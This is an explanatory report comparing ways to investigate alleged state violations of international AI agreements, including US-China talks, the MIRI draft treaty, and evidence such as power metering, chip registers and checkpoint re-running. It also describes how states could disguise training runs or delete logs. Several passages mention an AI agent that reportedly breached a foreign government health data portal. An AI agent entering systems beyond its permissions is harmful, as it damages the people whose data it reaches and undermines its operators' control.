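# Who should investigate when a state is accused of breaking an AI agreement? Four institutional options compared

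## What is a dispute over compliance with an AI agreement, and what exists to settle one today?

An AI agreement is a commitment between states about how they will build or use artificial intelligence. It might cap the computing power used to train a single model, ban uses such as designing biological weapons, or require each government to warn the others when one of its systems causes damage abroad. A compliance dispute starts when one party says that another has broken the agreement and the accused state denies it or does not answer, so someone has to find out what happened.

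Nuclear and chemical arms control have had inspectors to check compliance for decades, but no AI agreement now in force appears to provide for any. The commitments between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are political promises, and neither government has published a procedure for checking that the other keeps them.

### What happens after an accusation

People use the word "verification" for several different jobs, and a recent promise helps to pull them apart. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that President Donald Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Reuters' account of the interview appeared in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Suppose, purely as an illustration,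 that one of the two governments later accuses the other of letting an AI system launch an attack on its own. Four steps could be in play:

- Routine verification is scheduled monitoring and inspection of declared sites, and it needs no accusation. Here it might mean regular visits to command centres, to check that the software really waits for an officer's approval.
- Fact-finding means establishing what happened in the case at hand. Investigators would look for the record of the approval: who gave it, at what time, and what that person had seen. They might ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a place that another party suspects, declared or not.
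- A ruling on the law settles whether those facts amount to a breach. Was the operation "major"? Does an officer who waved through hundreds of targets in a minute count as "involved"?
- The response is whatever other states then do about it, from a demand for changes to sanctions, or nothing at all.

Different bodies can carry out these steps, so a team can do the fact-finding without any power over the other three. It can report that no officer approved the strike and leave the legal meaning of that fact to lawyers. A government that would never let foreigners judge it might still let them collect logs, though this is a guess, and no state has made such an offer for AI.

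The steps overlap in one place. Investigators have to know what the rule forbids before they can decide what to look for. In this example they would not know, so even a perfectly staffed investigation would stall at the start. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

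### Who could investigate

Four kinds of investigator are plausible. All four have precedents in arms control, and none of them exists for AI.

1. Inspectors inside an international AI agency. States would sign a treaty, the treaty would create an organisation, and the organisation would employ permanent inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A full treaty text for AI does exist, the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, but it is a research group's proposal and has no official standing.
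2. A United Nations mechanism that starts up on request. Between cases it would consist of little more than a roster, meaning a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism of this type (the UNSGM) for alleged use of chemical and biological weapons.
3. A panel of experts for one dispute. The two sides, or some body that both accept, would pick a handful of specialists and give them a question and a deadline. The panel would dissolve once it had reported.
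4. Rival states inspecting each other. Each side would send its own officials to the other's sites, with no organisation in between, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

### How to compare them

Speed here means the time from the accusation to a finding definite enough for other governments to act on. Weeks of haggling over visas and access therefore count against an option, as does the time it takes to recruit a team from scratch.

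Expertise here means only the team's ability to interpret AI evidence, such as the logs of a training run, the records of a data centre's chips, or the behaviour of a model under test. A body of experienced diplomats and weapons inspectors could therefore lack it.

Confidentiality covers what the accused state and its companies risk revealing. The most valuable item is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Military secrets are also at risk, as are trade secrets, because private companies build most of the systems an agreement would cover. These companies have their own reasons to keep a foreign government's experts out of their facilities.

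Resistance to veto is a count of veto points, the stages at which a single state can stop the investigation by a vote, by refusing access or by ending a mandate. A lower count is better. The measure is crude because it weights all veto points equally, even though an accused state that turns inspectors away draws suspicion that a state casting a procedural vote may not. But people can check each other's count even if they disagree about everything else. The count matters more than usual for AI because the United States and China, the two states most likely to be accused, are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each could veto an investigation under any option that needs the Council's approval.

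Doing well on one of these tests can mean doing worse on another. Wide and immediate access speeds up an investigation but makes leaks more likely. The people best able to read a frontier company's training logs often have a conflict of interest because they have worked for one of its competitors. No option is likely to do best on every test, so the comparison should focus on which weaknesses are tolerable in a given dispute.

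### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Any arrangement that depends on particular officials and has no staff or budget of its own could end the same way.

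The United States and China resumed AI talks in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The White House published the results late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

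The part about AI in the White House text is very short. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it sets up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two sides also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but kept the word "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference in wording is harmless in itself, but an investigator would want a single text to judge conduct against, and each government has published its own.

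Neither version defines an incident. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the Straits Times article whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end of the line. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

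Experts interviewed by the US broadcaster VOA suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) getting into computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack that an AI system sets off by accident and that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

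A hotline alone cannot settle Sisson's distinction. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and nobody took that for an act of war by the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom the Straits Times quoted from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined the same thing happening to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and could not see how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would let Washington tell Beijing that the breach was an accident, but Beijing would have no way to check.

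The September arrangement, as published, is also too vague for a state to violate, because nobody has said what counts as an incident or how soon it must be reported. The clearest sign that someone has noticed is a Chinese commentary by the account Yuyuan Tantian, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary then listed what needed settling: shared grades of risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow when a side fails to report. The last item is the beginning of a compliance clause, but it is only a commentator's suggestion, and nobody has published a draft.

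Bessent's own agenda was softer. In a 10 November speech, reported in The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

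Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout contained a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent made the understanding on military AI public a day later in a television interview, where he also complained that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. That is an accusation by one state against another, but not a compliance dispute, because no published commitment between the two countries covers such use.

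The formal exchange due in November was a separate event. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month, so by then it had produced nothing public. Abiri wanted the next round to take up what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least give a future investigator something to check.

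### What governments and companies say they want

The widest public airing of positions took place at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days before the US-China announcement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for more than any government did. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that he wanted a shared set of standards for testing models, stronger systems of evaluation and verification, international reporting of serious safety incidents, and international agreements to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons. These cover routine verification and notification fairly well. Neither that report nor Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, which quotes him at more length, includes anything from him on who should investigate when a state is accused. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that laboratories in San Francisco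 should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments answerable to the public should help shape them.

The American government opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

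None of these governments proposed inspections in the reported speeches. China's position sounds more favourable to international mechanisms, but "emergency response" could mean just a telephone line, and Fu, as reported, did not commit Beijing to opening a data centre to anyone.

The United States has since repeated its refusal. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the country opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had given the underlying reason more bluntly in September, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing technology, but inspections also give outsiders access, and a government that believes it is a year or more ahead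 will ask what inspectors might learn and take home.

He has been less absolute about safeguards in general. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed, during a visit to China, that some minimal guardrails would be a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which drew on Reuters.

Of the four options, an international agency is the most affected by the American refusal, because it needs a treaty and a permanent institution. But Kratsios objected to a body that regulates, which a fact-finding team would not do. A panel for one dispute, or an exchange of visits between two governments, could in principle exist without anything he rejected. This is an inference from his wording, and no American official has endorsed either idea.

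Other institutions have appeared, but their published descriptions mention no investigative powers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, where the Secretary-General called for a global governance system. Ten days later, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* puts its membership at 37 states, mostly from the Global South, and compares it with Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories. An inspectorate that grew out of either group would struggle to convince the other side that its findings were impartial.

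Chan told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, an agency with its own inspectors is a long way off, and the first compliance dispute may well concern a more modest matter, such as a government's failure to report an incident as required.

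## What would investigators have to find out, and what evidence could show it?

One state could accuse another of running an undeclared data centre, training a model above an agreed limit, allowing banned research, or hiding or misreporting an incident. Investigators would need different evidence for each. A building stays in place for years, but the power use that would reveal a training run can't be measured after the run ends, so investigators would need a meter's record of it.

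No AI agreement in force appears to limit the size of a training run, so the examples below take their numbers from the MIRI draft agreement, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States would also have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

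### An undeclared data centre

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs cooling equipment, heavy power lines and many people to build and run it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s together draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to make an office building stand out.

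Investigators could mistake an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant for a large data centre because it needs as much electricity. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors into smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. A state can also disguise a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions building it underground, pumping its waste heat into a large body of water, and putting it inside a power plant.

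For smaller sites, paperwork such as sales records, customs data and payments is better evidence, and investigators can study most of it from abroad. But these records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites visible in public sources, and intelligence agencies would presumably do better. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues believe that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. An accusation might therefore begin with chips that nobody can account for, before investigators know which building to inspect.

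Under the MIRI draft, each state would file a register of its chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then have to count the chips on site and check their serial numbers against the register and the manufacturers' sales records. An unregistered chip would point to a false declaration. If a registered chip were missing, the inspectors would still have to find out where it had gone.

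A mismatch alone proves little, because chips break, owners resell them and clerks make typing errors. The draft would rule out some of these explanations by requiring owners to treat a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, and states to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A state might still hide missing chips by trucking in others from another site just ahead of the inspectors, which the draft forbids. Inspectors could guard against this by visiting several sites on the same day. A state could also remove chips from a hidden site before investigators arrive. They may then find only an empty hall with a great deal of cooling, which is suspicious but doesn't prove what stood there.

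### How long a forbidden training run takes

A state could declare every chip it owns and still use them for a forbidden training run. The faster the chips work, the less time investigators have.

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its speed in the more precise 16-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their theoretical speed. Sixteen chips would then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would take roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

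That is why the draft exempts clusters of 16 chips. But 10,000 chips are 625 times as many, and 730 days divided by 625 is about 28 hours. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

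The table assumes that efficiency stays the same at every cluster size. It would probably fall as clusters grow, because chips in a big cluster spend more time waiting for one another, and Scher and colleagues call their settings "realistic but optimistic". If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic and achieved only a quarter of the theoretical speed, everything would take four times as long, so 10,000 chips would need just under five days and 100,000 would need about 11 hours.

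The MIRI draft, which sets unusually tight deadlines, would give inspectors access within 24 hours of a decision to send them. If the run began at the moment of the decision and inspectors arrived 24 hours later, they would catch the last four hours of a run on 10,000 chips but miss the end of a run on 100,000 chips by 21 hours. Suspicion also takes time to form and governments take time to decide, so inspectors should expect to arrive after the run has ended and to work from whatever traces remain.

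This depends heavily on how high the limit is. If an agreement set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, a run on 100,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach it, and an inspection could begin during the run. A stricter limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but a state can break it within hours. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Negotiators might therefore have to keep lowering the limit to prevent dangerous capabilities, which would make it faster to break.

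### What remains after the run

**Power.** About once a second during training, all the chips compute at high power and then drop to low power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's electricity supply, outside the operator's control, could detect this cycle. When the operator did nothing to hide it, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways to disguise the cycle, and only making the amount of work vary widely from step to step worked. In its strongest form, this disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed between two and nearly four times as much computation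 to train an equally good model while using the disguise.

These are good results, but they come from simulated power data because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. The meter also detects only a rhythm in the power draw, so another job with a similar cycle would set it off. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a real chip, a single Nvidia H200, and distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Using this method on 10,000 chips would mean letting foreigners attach a probe to each one, which few governments would allow.

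The harder problem for an investigation after the fact is that someone must have installed the meter beforehand. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings a second, and ordinary electricity records are no substitute. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the amount of computation from a site's total energy use, but warn that this may catch only large violations. By a rough calculation, ten thousand H100s running at 700 watts each for 28 hours use about 200 megawatt-hours. A 10-megawatt data centre can use 240 megawatt-hours on an ordinary day, so its electricity bill would look much the same whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

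**Network traffic.** Training moves far more data between chips than inference does, so heavy traffic inside a cluster is a clue, but only if someone recorded it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record that would outlast the run. A device would capture everything that enters or leaves the data centre and compute a timestamped hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data). In a later dispute, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the stored hashes, which would make it very hard to give a false account of past activity. But the scheme covers only the cluster with the device, so investigators would learn nothing from it about a second cluster that the state never declared.

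Data centres keep logs of which job ran on which chips and for how long. These logs are the most direct evidence of a run's size, but the accused holds them and can edit or delete them. Wasil and colleagues think inspections probably won't be able to expose a forbidden training run until chips record their own activity. Without such chips, inspectors may be able to establish what hardware is at a site but not what it has been used for.

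If investigators can trust the logs, they can use compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They add up the hours the chips were available, subtract the hours they can tie to legitimate work, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

The accounts of chip use have to be very accurate. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 280,000 of them, less than 4%. With 100,000 chips, the share drops to 0.4%. Chips crash, sit idle and wait for data, so an honest operator could have an unexplained gap of that size every month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, is fairly optimistic about verification, but it focuses on larger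 violations, in which thousands of chips run for several months.

**Saved copies and re-running.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so that a crash does not cost them the whole run. Checkpoints let investigators test a developer's account of what it did:

1. The developer hands over its code, its training data and two successive checkpoints.
2. The investigators load the earlier checkpoint on computers that both sides trust.
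3. They run the declared training steps.
4. They compare the result with the later checkpoint.

If the two match, the declared work produced that stretch of the run. The match will rarely be perfect, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order and tiny differences accumulate, so the two sides need to agree on a tolerance. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data designed to pass such a test dishonestly. Re-running 1% of a 10²⁴-operation run takes only 10²² operations, or about a week on 16 H100s. But the test exposes the developer's most valuable secrets unless the investigators use methods that hide them.

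Re-running a training job can confirm only what the developer declared. A state that ran a secret job alongside a legal one could hand over accurate checkpoints from the legal one and delete those from the secret one in minutes. It would want to keep the secret job's finished model, but the weights fit on a few storage drives, which could be anywhere in the country.

**Interviews.** Engineers remember what they did long after the logs are gone, and their accounts can contradict one another or the records. Investigators can question people who have moved abroad without access to the country. They have to meet the rest on the accused state's territory or with its permission, and under the MIRI draft an official of the home state might sit in. Baker and colleagues think the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. A 28-hour run may need only a handful of accomplices, which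 leaves fewer people who might have second thoughts and come forward.

Baker and colleagues nonetheless regard interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work as the methods closest to being ready. They expect that states could get around technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. An investigator appointed now would therefore rely mostly on people and documents.

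### Banned research

The MIRI draft would also forbid some research, such as work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The reasoning is that a limit on computation becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of it.

This is the hardest accusation to investigate from outside. The research may need no more than a few people and ordinary computers, and the draft would allow anyone to train models below 10²² FLOP without oversight. A team with 16 H100s could run a week-long experiment, change something and start again, while staying below both the training limit and the number of chips that must be declared.

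The evidence would consist of code, notebooks, draft papers, grant applications and employment records, mostly stored on the institution's own computers. Interviews matter more here than anywhere else, because staff who delete the files will still remember the ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they consider it feasible to track a significant fraction of the leading researchers. A well-known scientist who stops publishing and whose new employer is unknown would attract attention, though she may only have retired.

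Forbidden research can also leave evidence in the code used to train AI systems. Under the draft, inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only methods from an approved list, and a new method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden work to find it. The accused state could reply that the method dates from before the agreement, that a student found it by accident, or that it came out of permitted research on, say, medical diagnosis. Even if investigators established who wrote each line of code and when, they might still disagree about whether the work was "research that would materially advance" AI in the forbidden direction.

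### A concealed or misreported incident

A US-China incident channel is planned, so this may well be the first kind of dispute to arise. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not now verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and answer only "maybe" on whether they could in five years. What follows is mostly inference from how computer intrusions work in general.

Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a hospital network abroad, as an OpenAI agent reportedly did with an Australian government health portal. Unlike in the other cases, the accuser holds much of the evidence. The hospital has records of the connections and of the files the agent opened, and investigators can copy these without asking the accused state for anything. The company that ran the agent has the rest of the evidence, which is the instructions the agent received, the record of its actions,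 and the permissions staff had given it. Investigators would need the company's evidence to tell an accident from an attack.

Investigators would also have to establish who knew about the breach, and when. A company may discover a breach in March and tell its government in May, and the government may pass on a softened account in June. Only internal messages and interviews could show whether the company or the government concealed the incident. If the country has no law requiring companies to report incidents, the government can truthfully say it did not know.

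Records of this kind often last only weeks or months because operators overwrite old logs to save space, so an early request to preserve them would help more than an early visit. The accused can delete entries from its logs, and a victim with a political motive can add false entries to its own. Criminals might also have used a stolen copy of the model, or routed an attack through the accused country's servers. The best protection is to compare records from three or four independent places, such as the victim, the developer, the cloud provider and the telephone companies in between, since forging all of them consistently is difficult.

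### Why a chemical is easier to judge than a computation

An investigation into chemical weapons can depend on a laboratory result. Investigators collect soil and send portions to separate laboratories, which each report whether it contains sarin. Nobody has an innocent reason to release sarin in a residential street, so finding it there is strong evidence of a violation. A chlorine finding is harder to interpret, because waterworks use chlorine every day.

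Computation presents a dual-use problem similar to chlorine's, because the same equipment, doing much the same arithmetic, can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report states that "Most chips that are used to run AI can also be used for training." No single operation is illegal, but a run can be illegal because of its total size, the methods it used or the developer's failure to declare it. Investigators cannot determine any of these from the hardware.

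Even the total can be disputed. A developer might carry out three approved runs of 4 × 10²³ FLOP each and combine the results. Each run was well under the limit if they were separate projects, but if they were stages of one project, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer broke the rule. Investigators who measured every operation correctly would still have to judge what the developer was trying to do.

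The boundary between training and running a model is also becoming less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more capability out of computation after training. Reinforcement learning, a common technique, already mixes the two. The model produces many answers, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were, which is training. An agreement would have to specify whether the computation used to produce the answers counts towards the limit.

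An accused state cannot easily prove its innocence. In a chemical weapons case, clean soil samples from a suspected site are some evidence that nobody released a nerve agent there. But to show that no forbidden AI run took place, a state would have to account for nearly every hour of every chip, including those at military and intelligence sites. An honest government might refuse to do this, and investigators could not tell its refusal from a guilty government's.

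## How would inspectors inside an international AI agency investigate?

The MIRI draft agreement is the closest thing to a rulebook for AI inspectors. Article III covers who can vote, Article X covers challenge inspections and Article XI covers disputes. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example and say its numbers are guesses that need further study.

The draft would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, to make decisions, and a technical body to keep the chip registers, choose monitoring methods and arrange inspections. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and could recall them. The technical body would have its own staff, but challenge inspectors would not have to be among them. They would come from lists of approved inspectors that the technical body keeps with the member states. This arrangement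 is looser than the IAEA's career inspectorate and more like a permanent office with a roster of inspectors.

### From a complaint to a ruling

Any member could open a dispute by notifying the state it suspects, with a copy to the Council and the director-general. Only three of the later steps have a deadline.

| Step | Deadline | Could the accused state stop the process here? |
|---|---|---|
| The accused acknowledges the notice | 36 hours | No, the accuser can go to the Council anyway |
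| The accused explains itself | 5 days | No, for the same reason |
| The Council decides whether to inspect | None | Yes, if it has a seat on the Council |
| Accused and accuser approve the inspectors | None | Yes, by rejecting names |
| The accused opens the site | 24 hours after the Council's decision | Yes, but only by breaking the agreement |
| The inspectors do their work | None | Only by obstructing them |
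| The inspectors report to the Council | None | No |
| The Council rules on whether there was a violation | None | Yes, if it has a seat on the Council |

Suppose the United States suspects China of running 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site and sends its notice at 9 a.m. on a Monday. China has until 9 p.m. on Tuesday to acknowledge it and until Saturday morning to explain. If the Council then approved an inspection immediately and China took the full 24 hours to admit the inspectors, they would enter the site on Sunday, six days after the notice.

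That is too slow to catch a run in progress. With 10,000 chips, a forbidden run takes about 28 hours, so one that began when the notice arrived would be over by early Tuesday afternoon. China could acknowledge the notice that evening and still meet the deadline. About 2,000 chips could finish the same run in six days.

Washington could save most of this time by not asking for an explanation. The draft appears to let any member request a challenge inspection directly if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The technical body's information division can also submit its own analysis to the Council without a member making an accusation. Either way, the Council would decide whether to ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter, which could take a day or a month. An accused state with a Council seat could delay an inspection by repeatedly asking for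 more evidence, without having to vote against it.

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines so that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. They allow five days for an answer, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and think even five may be too long. But governments would also need to know when to expect a ruling, and the draft does not specify this.

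During the 24 hours before entry, others could watch the accused party's site, and officials from a member state could search people and vehicles leaving it. This should stop anyone from driving away with 10,000 H100s, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. It would not stop an engineer inside from deleting logs, or from sending the finished model out over the network, since the article does not provide for cutting the connection.

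The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one state's territory. The commentary gives no reason for this limit, though it presumably protects states from harassment. The limit could constrain inspectors, because visiting five sites on the same day would presumably use a quarter of the year's allowance.

An agency would be in a much stronger position if the accusation concerned a declared data centre. Members would accept continuous verification there, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. During monitored training runs, the technical body could ask for copies of the model. If it could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off until the technical body was sure. The agency would therefore already have much of the evidence that an outside team would find missing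 after the event. The other three kinds of investigator would not normally have these records, because rival states see only what they have agreed to show each other and the other two start work only when someone complains.

The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's motive. Inspectors would therefore have to prove only the size of a run and the lack of permission.

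### The accused may have a vote

A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, and neither Article III nor Article X excludes the accused state from the decision. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. This is an inference from the two articles, and Scher and colleagues do not discuss it.

Such a block would be legal. A state that turns away inspectors sent by the Council breaks the agreement, but a Council member that votes against sending them does not. That member can say the evidence was too weak, even if it is protecting a friendly government. Enlarging the Council would make the problem worse, because each new member could also block any inspection.

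States without a seat on the Council would be weaker both as accusers and as accused. If Brazil accused the United States, it would need American consent for the inspection, and could take part in the Council's discussion only if invited. If the United States and China both suspected Brazil, Brazil would have no vote, though it could still reject inspectors or deny them access.

The draft has three veto points before anyone has established the facts: the Council's vote, the approval of the team and entry to the site. The ruling is a fourth, since it also appears to need consensus. Approving the team may be the least serious of these if states agree on the lists before a dispute arises. But an accused state could approve only people who know little about training large models, and the draft has no rule for what happens if the two sides cannot agree on anyone. Leaving the agreement to avoid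 an investigation would be slow, because a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating power this way. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and powerful states will join only if membership suits their security interests. A small Council can also change the rules quickly as the technology moves. The drafters wanted to centralise only what is necessary and leave each state as much autonomy as possible. They also point out that consensus makes it hard to weaken the agreement under short-term pressure.

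These are good reasons to give the two countries control over the rules, but weaker reasons to let a country vote on an inspection of its own data centres. The best defence of that vote is probably that the United States and China would not sign without it, and that an agreement with this weakness is better than none. That may be right, but the agency's inspectors would then be useful mainly for investigating other countries.

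### What happens if the vote fails

The draft's main fallback is for the United States and China to each run their own verification effort. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it knows. This weakens the draft's promise of confidentiality, under which inspectors are supposed to tell the Council only what bears on the agreement. A third country that admitted inspectors would have to assume that whatever reached the technical body would also reach the United States and China.

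Article XII would go further by letting a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, though a Council member that had taken the action could presumably block a finding against itself.

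The threat of a strike might persuade an innocent state to let inspectors in, but a strike would be a very poor substitute for an inspection. The accusing state would strike when neutral inspectors could not enter the building, which is also when it would be least sure what was inside. In a dispute between the United States and China, the target would also have nuclear weapons.

Whistleblowers offer a better way around a blocked Council vote, because they can speak to the technical body without the Council's permission. The draft would void any contract that forbids whistleblowers to report a violation, treat retaliation as a breach, and require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A whistleblower's account may not settle a case, but it could make a Council member's "no" vote much harder to defend in public.

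Another remedy would need only a small change to the draft, which already lets the director-general change the limit on training compute immediately when delay is a security risk. The new limit lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. If the draft extended this power to inspections, a team could enter first and the Council could vote later on whether it should stay. The draft would also have to suspend each member's veto over the technical body's decisions for those first few days. An accused Council member could still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would have to do so openly.

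### Inspections that nobody has to request

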